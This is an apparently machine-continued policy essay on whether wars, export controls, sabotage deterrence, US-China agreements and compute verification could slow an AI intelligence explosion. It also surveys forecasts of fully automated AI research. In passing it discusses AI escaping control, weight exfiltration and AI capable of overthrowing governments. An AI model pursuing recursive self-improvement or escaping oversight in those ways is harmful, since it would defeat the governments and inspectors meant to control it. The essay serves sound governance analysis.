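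If Moonshot is right, losing the chips would add about six months to each generation of its models. That is at least twice the 60 to 90 day waiting period Amodei proposes. If each generation still brought the same improvement, progress would be half as fast. However, this is a prediction by one company with an interest in showing that the rule hurts it, and the rule requires licences, which may not end all access. The dates of Moonshot's next two releases will be better evidence.

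Export controls can also weaken over time, because they encourage a rival to develop its own chips. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips handled substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Serving customers is easier than training a frontier model, so Huawei's chips are only a partial replacement for Nvidia's. But a China that made all its own AI chips would lose less if Taiwan's chip factories stopped production, which might make a war there slightly more likely.

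China is preparing its own controls. In October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas. It would exempt technology that is already public, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, October 2026).

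The Chinese draft would probably have little effect on an intelligence explosion in the United States, because American developers are ahead and do not depend on Chinese models. It would matter more to companies elsewhere that build on those models, though the exemption for public technology would protect many of them.

American export controls have a similar limitation, since they slow the countries that are behind and an explosion requires only one developer. The controls may even help the leaders by leaving more of TSMC's limited output for American buyers. But they could also make a slowdown easier for American policymakers to accept, because a country with a two-year lead would still be ahead after a delay of several months.

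### Sabotage as a deterrent

The threat of conflict might restrain AI even if nobody fought. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call this possibility Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. Their argument runs as follows:

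1. A country with sole control of AI far beyond human ability could quickly develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces.
2. Rivals could not rely on that country's promises, or on its ability to keep the AI under control, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. The most plausible route to such AI is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research on its successors. This would take months, and other countries could detect it.
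4. Rivals could disrupt the project, because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security.
5. A government that expected sabotage would therefore avoid a recursion, or agree to inspections that reassured its rivals.

An intelligence recursion is the fully automated loop that could produce a software explosion. If the argument is right, deterrence would work against a software explosion, which is the kind that a chip shortage is least able to stop.

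Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, question the first premise, that a country could get far enough ahead, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. That depends on how strongly the software loop accelerates, which researchers have not settled. But the mere possibility that a rival would gain complete dominance could be enough to frighten a government.

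Detection is a more serious problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that governments can count chips and data centres more easily than they can see new algorithms. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. Research is also spread across many companies and sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.

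A government might mistake a new cloud computing service for recursive self-improvement in AI and attack it, or miss real recursive self-improvement until it was too late. Spying to check on a rival's research looks much like spying to steal it, so monitoring could raise tensions.

There is also no clear moment when a recursion begins. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, a research institute sceptical of the scheme, expects AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly, so a country could move towards a recursion in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, AI's share of Anthropic's research grew fast in 2026, but no single week of that growth would have given China an obvious reason to act. Inspections would help, but a government might have to make threats to get them, and without inspections it would not know when to carry out those threats.

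Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never required exact limits. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. That time helps only if foreign governments notice the recursion early, and even American regulators know little about how companies use AI internally.

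Even successful sabotage would probably only delay a project. MIRI notes that developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model, and that large amounts of computing hardware are hard to disable all at once. In war games described by a participant, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued at a slower pace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that deterrence is more likely to slow AI than to halt it permanently.

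Threatening only to delay a country's AI programme may not persuade the country to stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a country that halts its own programme loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed the programme. It might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence would be useful even if it continued, because the country would have to divert money from research to protecting its projects.

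Protecting data centres also carries risks. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if data centres became safe from covert interference, the only remaining threat would be an open military strike. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a heavily protected AI project as evidence of hostile intentions, but a country could have innocent reasons to protect one. The UAE, for example, began considering putting data centres underground after the Iranian strikes.

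The two sides disagree most about the risk of escalation. Arnold describes a spiral in which each country thinks the other is about to attack and so decides to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this could happen but blame the race to superintelligence, which they think would lead to conflict with or without their proposals. Their essay compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Five months after they published it, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, so the comparison does little to ease fears of escalation.

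Iran's strikes show that a government will attack commercial data centres in a war. Iran's stated reason was Amazon's support for the American military, so the strikes are not evidence that a government would start a war to stop AI research. MIRI asks why countries have not already gone beyond export controls and threatened each other's AI projects, if the danger is as great as the theory assumes. One possible answer is that most governments do not yet think a recursion is near. If so, deterrence would begin to work only when officials became alarmed, which might be after the recursion had started.

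Frelinger and Mueller (2026), strategists at the research organisation RAND, want to make American AI resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival would gain little by striking first (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*). Their RAND colleague Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Resilience alone could make war less likely while leaving each country free to accelerate AI development, so the threat of war would do less to slow an intelligence explosion.

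### How war speeds research up

Wars have often made governments spend far more on research. In *Inventing the Endless Frontier* (2020), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised much of America's civilian science for the Second World War. The office signed more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities. The government spent 10 to 100 times as much on research as before the war.

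In mid-1942, the United States had enough penicillin to treat about ten patients. Two years later, it had 2.3 million doses ready for the invasion of Normandy. Gross and Sampat also found that places that received wartime contracts became centres of invention, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. A war could therefore speed up research long after the fighting ended.

Governments at war can also get round shortages that would stop a company. The Second World War made copper scarce, so the Manhattan Project borrowed about 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to use in its magnets instead. An AI project with the same priority might get first claim on chips, electricity and building permits. A national emergency would probably also end the local moratoria that now delay data centres.

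A war could also bring rival companies together. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post with a simple simulation, assumes that American companies would merge their efforts after an invasion, multiplying the leading project's computing power by 2.5. In the simulation, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the project would immediately work about 58% faster, even as deliveries of new chips fell. These numbers are assumptions, but the mechanism is realistic because frontier developers now split their chips between competing projects that duplicate some of each other's work.

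The Second World War is an imperfect guide to what a government could do for AI. Research was poorly funded in 1940, so the government could increase spending many times over. There is less room to do this for AI, because ten times what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on capital projects in 2026 could be nearly a quarter of America's annual economic output. A government would have to help mostly through priority, secrecy and looser rules, which are harder to measure than money and might achieve less.

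America's wartime laboratories and most of their suppliers were also out of the enemy's reach. In a war over Taiwan, the most important factories for AI would be on the battlefield, so a government that ordered a tenfold increase in AI research might be unable to buy the chips it needed.

### When conflict brakes and when it accelerates

A conflict's effect depends mainly on whether it removes computing power or only makes countries afraid of falling behind. It also depends on how much of AI research still needs more chips and people. The table gives the most likely effect of each kind of conflict on frontier AI progress, judging from the evidence above.

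| Conflict | Before AI does all the research | After AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Taiwan's chip factories | Delay, possibly of years | Little effect on a software explosion, near-stop for explosions that need new chips |
| Strikes on data centres in the Gulf | Delay of about a month at most | Little effect |
| Export controls on China | Slower progress in China, little change in the US | Lower chance of an explosion in China |
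| Sabotage of a leading project | Delay of unknown length | Delay, with a high risk of war |
| Arms race without fighting | Faster progress | Faster progress and weaker limits |

An arms race without fighting is the most worrying case for anyone who wants AI to slow down, because research becomes as urgent as in wartime while factories keep working. Such a race could begin without an invasion or blockade. A serious crisis over Taiwan would strengthen the fear in Washington that regulating AI means losing to China, even before it delayed any chip shipments.

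A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories would slow an intelligence explosion the most, but it might come too late. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, and Taiwan isn't invaded before 2028, the chips that exist when the war begins might be enough for a software explosion. If automation takes until the early 2030s, a war or blockade could delay it by several years, and forecasters consider a blockade in that period quite likely.

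## Whether limits can hold among rival companies and states

An arms race gives each country a reason to break a limit on AI research, even if all of them would be safer keeping it. Rival companies are in much the same position. This is the main argument that human bottlenecks will fail, and it is much stronger against limits that must last decades than against those that need to last only a few years.

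### The competition argument

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked whether AI that could replace most human workers would make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times as fast as rich economies grow now. They gave about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth would happen before 2100, and considered regulation one of the more serious obstacles.

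Strict regulation could be enough to prevent explosive growth, in their view. Training advanced AI takes so much computing power and data that developers can't easily hide it. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, ban unsupervised AI in places such as courtrooms and hospitals, or interpret copyright law so that developers lose much of their training data. A frightening accident could make such rules popular.

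Erdil and Besiroglu then give three reasons to doubt that the rules would last:

- The incentives to break them are strong. AI that could do most jobs would be worth far more than any other recent invention, and it could give a country an overwhelming military advantage.
- Many separate companies and governments would have to obey, possibly across the whole world.
- Developing AI keeps getting cheaper. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence needs no more energy or data than a person uses, so a ban might eventually require surveillance on a scale no government has attempted.

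The first two reasons reinforce each other. If one economy grew at 30% a year and a rival grew at 3%, the first would become about ten times larger relative to the second over ten years. A government that held back alone could therefore lose its international standing within a decade.

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has not stopped more countries from getting the bomb. They also cite England's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers until the government gave up.

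They conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, but they would count it as doing so only if it kept growth near its historical rate for several decades. They accept that regulation may cause a delay. An intelligence explosion could be over within a year or two, so a limit that collapsed after five years would fail their test but still greatly affect when the explosion happened and how prepared people were.

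### The three premises in 2026

The incentives are as strong as Erdil and Besiroglu expected. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But there are now incentives to slow down too. The heads of several leading AI companies have called for slower development. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slow (cited in josefely, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 2026).

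Many companies can build a good model, but for now only a few have enough chips to run huge numbers of AI researchers, and an explosion would probably start at one of them. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a congressional committee, notes that Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

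The gap between models is much narrower. In May 2026 the best open models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If everyone else kept up their pace, the United States would lose its lead if it paused for more than four months. But part of the followers' progress comes from training on the leaders' outputs, and if the leaders stopped, there would soon be nothing new to copy. The gap would therefore probably take more than four months to close, though nobody has measured how much longer.

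The premise about falling costs has held up best. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine or 16 months. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which means doubling about every seven and a half months. Erdil and Besiroglu also report that the price of computing power halves roughly every two and a half years. If the threefold gain and the fall in prices both continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in five years.

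Together, these facts suggest that a limit would be easiest to enforce in its first few years. After that, more and more organisations could afford to break it.

### A two-player model

A simple game shows why rivals might race even if both would prefer to slow down. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or slow down. In each cell, the first number is the result for the United States and the second is for China, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

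| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China slows down, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and josefely cites it as the reason that slowing down alone doesn't work.

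These numbers are based on the assumption that winning the race is the best outcome for a country, which would be wrong if the winner lost control of its own AI. Suppose both governments fear this enough to prefer slowing down together over racing ahead alone, so that the 3s and 4s in the table swap places. Each country then does best by making the same choice as its rival. If the numbers measure how much each result is worth, a country does better on average by slowing down when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to slow down too.

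Fear of uncontrolled AI can sustain limits only if the American and Chinese governments share it. If only the American government felt it, China would race whatever the United States did, and the Americans would race in response. Fear also doesn't make slowing down alone attractive, because a rival's uncontrolled AI could be as dangerous as one's own.

Inspections can help even when nobody is afraid. In the original table, a country that cheats on an agreement to slow down gets 4 if the other country doesn't notice, but only 2 if the other notices and starts racing. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is worth less on average once the chance of being caught is above 50%.

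The faster AI improves itself, the better inspections need to be, because they have to catch cheating early as well as reliably. In an explosion that lasted a year and a half, a country that cheated unnoticed for the first year would keep much of its head start. If getting caught late still left it with a payoff of 2.5, the chance of detection would have to be above two thirds to deter cheating.

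In the tabletop war games described in the previous section, people played the leaders of countries and companies in an imagined crisis. The United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and neither stopped its own. This roughly matches the table's prediction for rivals without inspections, but it is weak evidence. The players risk nothing, and the organisers decide how fast the AI improves and what each side can see. Repeating a game with the same assumptions adds little independent evidence.

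### Companies under one government

AI companies in the same country face a similar dilemma, but a law can bind all of them. Even voluntary restraint may require government help. Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without it.

Amodei also believes that competition can raise standards, in what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

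Leading by example probably works best for practices that put a company at little disadvantage, such as publishing risk assessments. A company that kept its best new model out of research for 90 days would fall behind a little with each model, and its rivals would gain by not following its example. Amodei also admits that the leading company, which has the most influence over the others, speeds up the field by staying in the lead.

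A pause by one company would achieve even less. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai discusses an Anthropic proposal for leading companies in several countries to pause under the same conditions, subject to effective verification. The analysis infers that both the United States and China would have to take part. It also describes the proposal as part of a broader strategy that includes Anthropic's defence and cybersecurity work. If Chinese officials view the proposal with the same suspicion, an American company may be poorly placed to propose such a pause.

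### Two designs for an agreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how two countries that expect each other to cheat could still make a deal:

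1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Few companies can design or make them, and all are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two.
2. They trace the existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which use as much electricity as a city. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
3. They move all these chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing.

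Companies would keep training and selling models under a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop raising it when AI was about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems would work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, inside data centres so secure that copying a model out over the network would take decades. The two governments would allow smarter AI only once they were confident that they had solved alignment.

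The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a stricter agreement, also led by the United States and China. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, with no set end date, until developers could continue without catastrophic risk. People could keep using today's AI. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and monitor many smaller ones. Countries would have to declare all but small clusters of AI chips and let inspectors check how their owners use them. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

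Plan A would set a rising limit followed by a temporary stop, while MIRI's draft would impose a stop from the beginning. The AI Futures Project doesn't want to wait much longer than a decade because agreements between rivals tend to collapse. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. But Plan A would let the two countries keep building chips, so if it collapsed in 2035, they would have far more computing power for a race than when they signed it.

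Neither agreement has much political support. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios that it was still worth recommending the best policy to people who would probably ignore it.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit on hardware

Both designs rely on controlling chips, and better algorithms let the same chips do more. The table gives a rough idea of how fast this could happen, using the rates of progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

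| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Time for a capped training run to match one 100 times larger | Time for a hidden 1.5% of chips to match the original total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Small training runs | 11 years | 10 years |
| 2.5-fold | Main training run at the frontier | 5 years | 4.6 years |
| 3-fold | Central estimate | 4.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 10-fold | Everything that goes into a model | 2 years | 1.8 years |

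After about four years at the central rate, a training run within MIRI's limit would be as good as one that used 10^26 operations at the start. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that. Inspectors would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year to keep the same ceiling on capability.

The last column tests Plan A's margin of safety. The AI Futures Project assumes that China, or the United States, secretly keeps the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors can't find. It calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. In the table, only the slowest rate of progress gives that much time. The comparison is crude, and a hidden project would also lack chips for large experiments, which would probably slow it further. Still, it shows that Plan A has to slow the discovery of algorithms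 as well as track hardware, and the plan includes measures to slow it.

Openness makes limits harder to enforce. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their safety work. A hidden project could then read about every new algorithm. Secrecy would slow the spread of ideas, but the public would be less able to judge how dangerous AI was. If only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each would also have to trust the other not to use it.

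MIRI's ban on dangerous research addresses the problem more directly, but it is the hardest part of either agreement to enforce, because a new algorithm can start as a few lines of mathematics. Limits on chips would help slow the search for better algorithms if researchers need large experiments, but if small ones are enough, the search could go on almost anywhere.

### Checking compliance

Inspectors would have to find out what a data centre was doing without learning the company's or government's secrets. For projects that use thousands of advanced chips, states could eventually combine six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If one method failed, another might still expose a violation.

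Engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these tools. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. A complete shutdown would be easier to check in the meantime, since a large data centre that has shut down uses very little electricity. It is much harder to confirm that a running data centre is serving customers and not improving the next model, which is what inspectors would need to do to enforce a waiting period or an AI R&D compute cap.

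*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that governments can make agreements easier to verify by investing in research and changing their own policies now, which would reduce costs and security concerns. But the paper describes severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, because a government would have to let a rival examine its military equipment. Limits on huge training runs are easier to verify than limits on which decisions a drone may make on its own.

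### What the United States and China have agreed

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people in charge of military decisions. In September 2026 they discussed AI in their regular trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington days later and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

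*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the channel. They are nearly identical, and the main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Harack and colleagues consider this kind of commitment hard to verify. In the same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet once more in mid-December.

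None of these steps limits how fast either country may develop AI. The hotline could make a later limit safer by letting officials ask about a suspicious event before they assume the worst. Shared testing methods would help even more, because two countries can't raise a capability ceiling together until they measure capability the same way.

### Who would gain from a deal

The United States is ahead in AI and would stay ahead under an agreement that slowed both countries equally, but it would lose its lead under one that let China catch up. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

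Plan A offers China a tie in the AI race. According to Alexander, the plan treats China's agreement as plausible because China is losing the race and shares many American worries about uncontrolled AI. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment.

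Friedman's objection is the most serious one to Plan A, because better inspections wouldn't resolve it. In terms of the earlier table, the two countries may both prefer slowing down together to racing and still fail to agree on which slowdown. Shared fear would help, since a government that thinks the race could kill its own citizens should care less about who is ahead. There is little public evidence that either government is that frightened.

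### Whether to pause before negotiating

Amodei and Lifland both want the United States to seek an agreement with China, but they disagree about what the US should do first. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He would slow American companies by law, keep export controls and pursue coordination with China as far as inspections allow. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid wasting their advantage.

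Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate a long slowdown along the lines of Plan A or MIRI's draft. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race anyway. Even then, he would go as slowly as possible without losing and try to slow China down too.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and the campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China must also sign. The common objection that a pause would give China the lead therefore doesn't apply to most of what they propose. It does apply to the first months of Lifland's plan, when only the United States would have stopped.

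Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. The American lead might barely cover the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, but not the many years Lifland thinks are necessary. Lifland therefore needs an agreement much more than Amodei does and is willing to risk more to get one.

They also differ on what would persuade China. A pause would reassure Beijing, but it would also reduce the pressure to sign, because Chinese companies could catch up while the talks continued. Export controls keep up the pressure but make the American offer look like an attempt to hold China back. The meeting in Shenzhen shows that China will agree to modest steps while the United States is tightening its controls, but a limit on research would require far more of both governments.

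Either approach would need inspections before a slowdown could last. If engineers started work on the monitoring technology in January 2027 and took the one to two years that Alexander expects, it would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will already be doing all AI research by then. Unless those forecasts are wrong or a pause comes first, the two countries would have to negotiate while the acceleration was under way, with cruder checks than either design assumes.

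## Expert forecasts and how to adjust the odds

Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion already allow for laws, pauses and wars, so they don't need to be lowered further. Forecasts that leave these factors out are too high as overall estimates. Forecasters rarely say whether they included them, so readers usually have to work it out from the question the forecasters answered.

### METR's pilot survey

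METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people who had finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament or done very well on a public forecasting site. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace, so a year's progress at the old rate would take four months. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

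The wording doesn't exclude regulation or war, so the estimates already include those risks, at least for participants who thought about them. But the estimates are an imperfect guide to the odds of an intelligence explosion, because a threefold acceleration is at the low end of what could count as one. Effective compute also rises when companies buy more chips, so a spending boom could help to meet the target without any feedback loop. Both groups, however, thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely.

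METR also asked how the answers would change if AI reached certain levels of research ability. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18% when they assumed that tests showed AI outperforming people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The experts' median barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. The participating experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

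Even with very capable AI researchers, the typical superforecaster expected something to keep progress from tripling in speed before 2029. The obstacle could be regulation, a shortage of chips for experiments or too little time, and the median forecasts don't distinguish between these explanations.

The two groups disagreed far more about consequences. For four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median odds were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The superforecasters cited human intervention, along with technical and physical barriers, as reasons to doubt that fast AI progress would cause such upheaval.

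The survey is so small that replacing one participant could noticeably change a median. One of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, another had a relevant master's degree, and three more had done machine learning research. The survey is also from August 2025. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which might have raised the participants' odds.

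### Forecasts by individuals

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there is at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He puts the chance at 30% for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

Clark's argument rests on technical trends. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of research papers, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. When AI systems tuned small language models, they achieved about half the improvement that human researchers did. Clark thinks that AI can't yet come up with radical new ideas, but that most AI research is methodical engineering and doesn't need them.

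Clark's forecast is about a capability and gives little information about whether progress would then accelerate. Davidson and colleagues' 50% estimate for software assumes that AI already does all the research. Multiplying the two gives about a 30% chance that AI research is fully automatable by the end of 2028 and that software progress then accelerates, if nobody intervenes. The result is only rough because, if automation comes that early, the feedback loop might also be unusually strong.

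In November 2026, two other forecasters gave odds for an intelligence explosion itself. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Patel describes these as the odds that such an explosion happens, which suggests they are overall estimates. An expectation of strict regulation is probably not the main reason Erdil's figure is lower, since he and Besiroglu thought in 2023 that regulation was unlikely to block explosive growth. It is less clear whether Kokotajlo's figure is an overall estimate, because his colleagues at the AI Futures Project publish timelines that assume nobody deliberately slows progress.

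Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, excludes slowdowns from his forecast more clearly. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance that, "absent any slowing down", AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. His odds don't account for such a pause, so anyone who thinks companies might take his advice should lower them.

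| Forecast | Odds | Does it allow for human bottlenecks? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's experts: threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | Yes, from the wording |
| METR's superforecasters: the same | 8% | Yes, from the wording |
| Clark: AI that could build its successor by the end of 2028 | 60% or more | Unclear, but the evidence is technical |
| Erdil: explosion to beyond human experts before 2029 | About 20% | Probably |
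| Kokotajlo: the same | Above 50% | Unclear |
| Christiano: AI able to overthrow the government within a year | 1 in 3 | Not for deliberate slowing |
| Davidson and colleagues: acceleration after full automation | 50%, 75% and 90% | No |

To adjust the odds of an intelligence explosion for a possible event, a forecaster needs both the chance that the event happens and the chance that it would prevent an explosion if it did. Forecasting platforms can supply the first number, but usually not the second. The Metaculus forecast of a 40% chance that China blockades Taiwan before 2030 doesn't estimate how a blockade would affect AI research. A forecast about a treaty or licensing law would have the same limitation, because governments might sign a treaty that doesn't bind them, or pass a law after the acceleration has started.

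### Pricing each obstacle separately

Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer made the best-known attempt to supply both halves in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They define transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. That includes physical work, so their target is closer to the result of a full-stack explosion than to that of a software explosion.

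"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten conditions and multiplies the odds of meeting each one, assuming the earlier ones are met. Five are technical: a 60% chance that developers invent the necessary algorithms, 40% that AI learns faster than people do, 16% that it costs less than $25 an hour to run, 60% that cheap and capable robots exist, and 46% that chip and power production grow massively. Multiplied together, these come to about 1%. The other five conditions each require avoiding a different kind of derailment.

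| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five | 38% | 72% |

Multiplying 1% by 38% gives their final answer of about 0.4%.

The chance of derailment falls from 62% by 2043 to 28% by 2100, although the later date leaves more time for things to go wrong. More than half of the 62% must therefore be delay, where the obstacle pushes transformative AGI past 2043 but it still arrives later in the century. Applying the 38% chance of avoiding derailment by 2043 to a forecast with no deadline would treat all that delay as prevention.

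Pandemics are not human bottlenecks, and depressions usually aren't either. Counting only regulation and war, there is a 49% chance that they don't delay an intelligence explosion past 2043 and an 81% chance that they don't delay it past 2100.

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer multiply a 40% chance of war by a 75% chance that the war delays transformative AGI past the deadline. The 40% covers about 20 years, so it can't be applied unchanged to a software explosion lasting a year and a half. If the risk is constant, it is 2.5% a year, and the chance that a war breaks out during the explosion is just under 4%. The real risk could be higher, since the explosion might itself provoke a war.

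### The trouble with long chains of conditions

Ten probabilities multiplied together nearly always give a small number, even when each seems reasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. That comes to less than 2%. After Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

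Yudkowsky, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), explains that a forecaster estimating the odds of a later stage must assume that every earlier stage was passed. If Trump had passed four stages, then Silver had underestimated him from the beginning, so the last two were easier than they had looked.

There is nothing wrong with the arithmetic itself. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

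and the rule extends to ten. The mistake is to use the ordinary probability of B where the formula needs its probability in a world where A has already happened. Kaufman thought Yudkowsky had too few examples to call the method a fallacy, and pointed out that businesses routinely multiply stages to estimate how many potential customers will end up buying.

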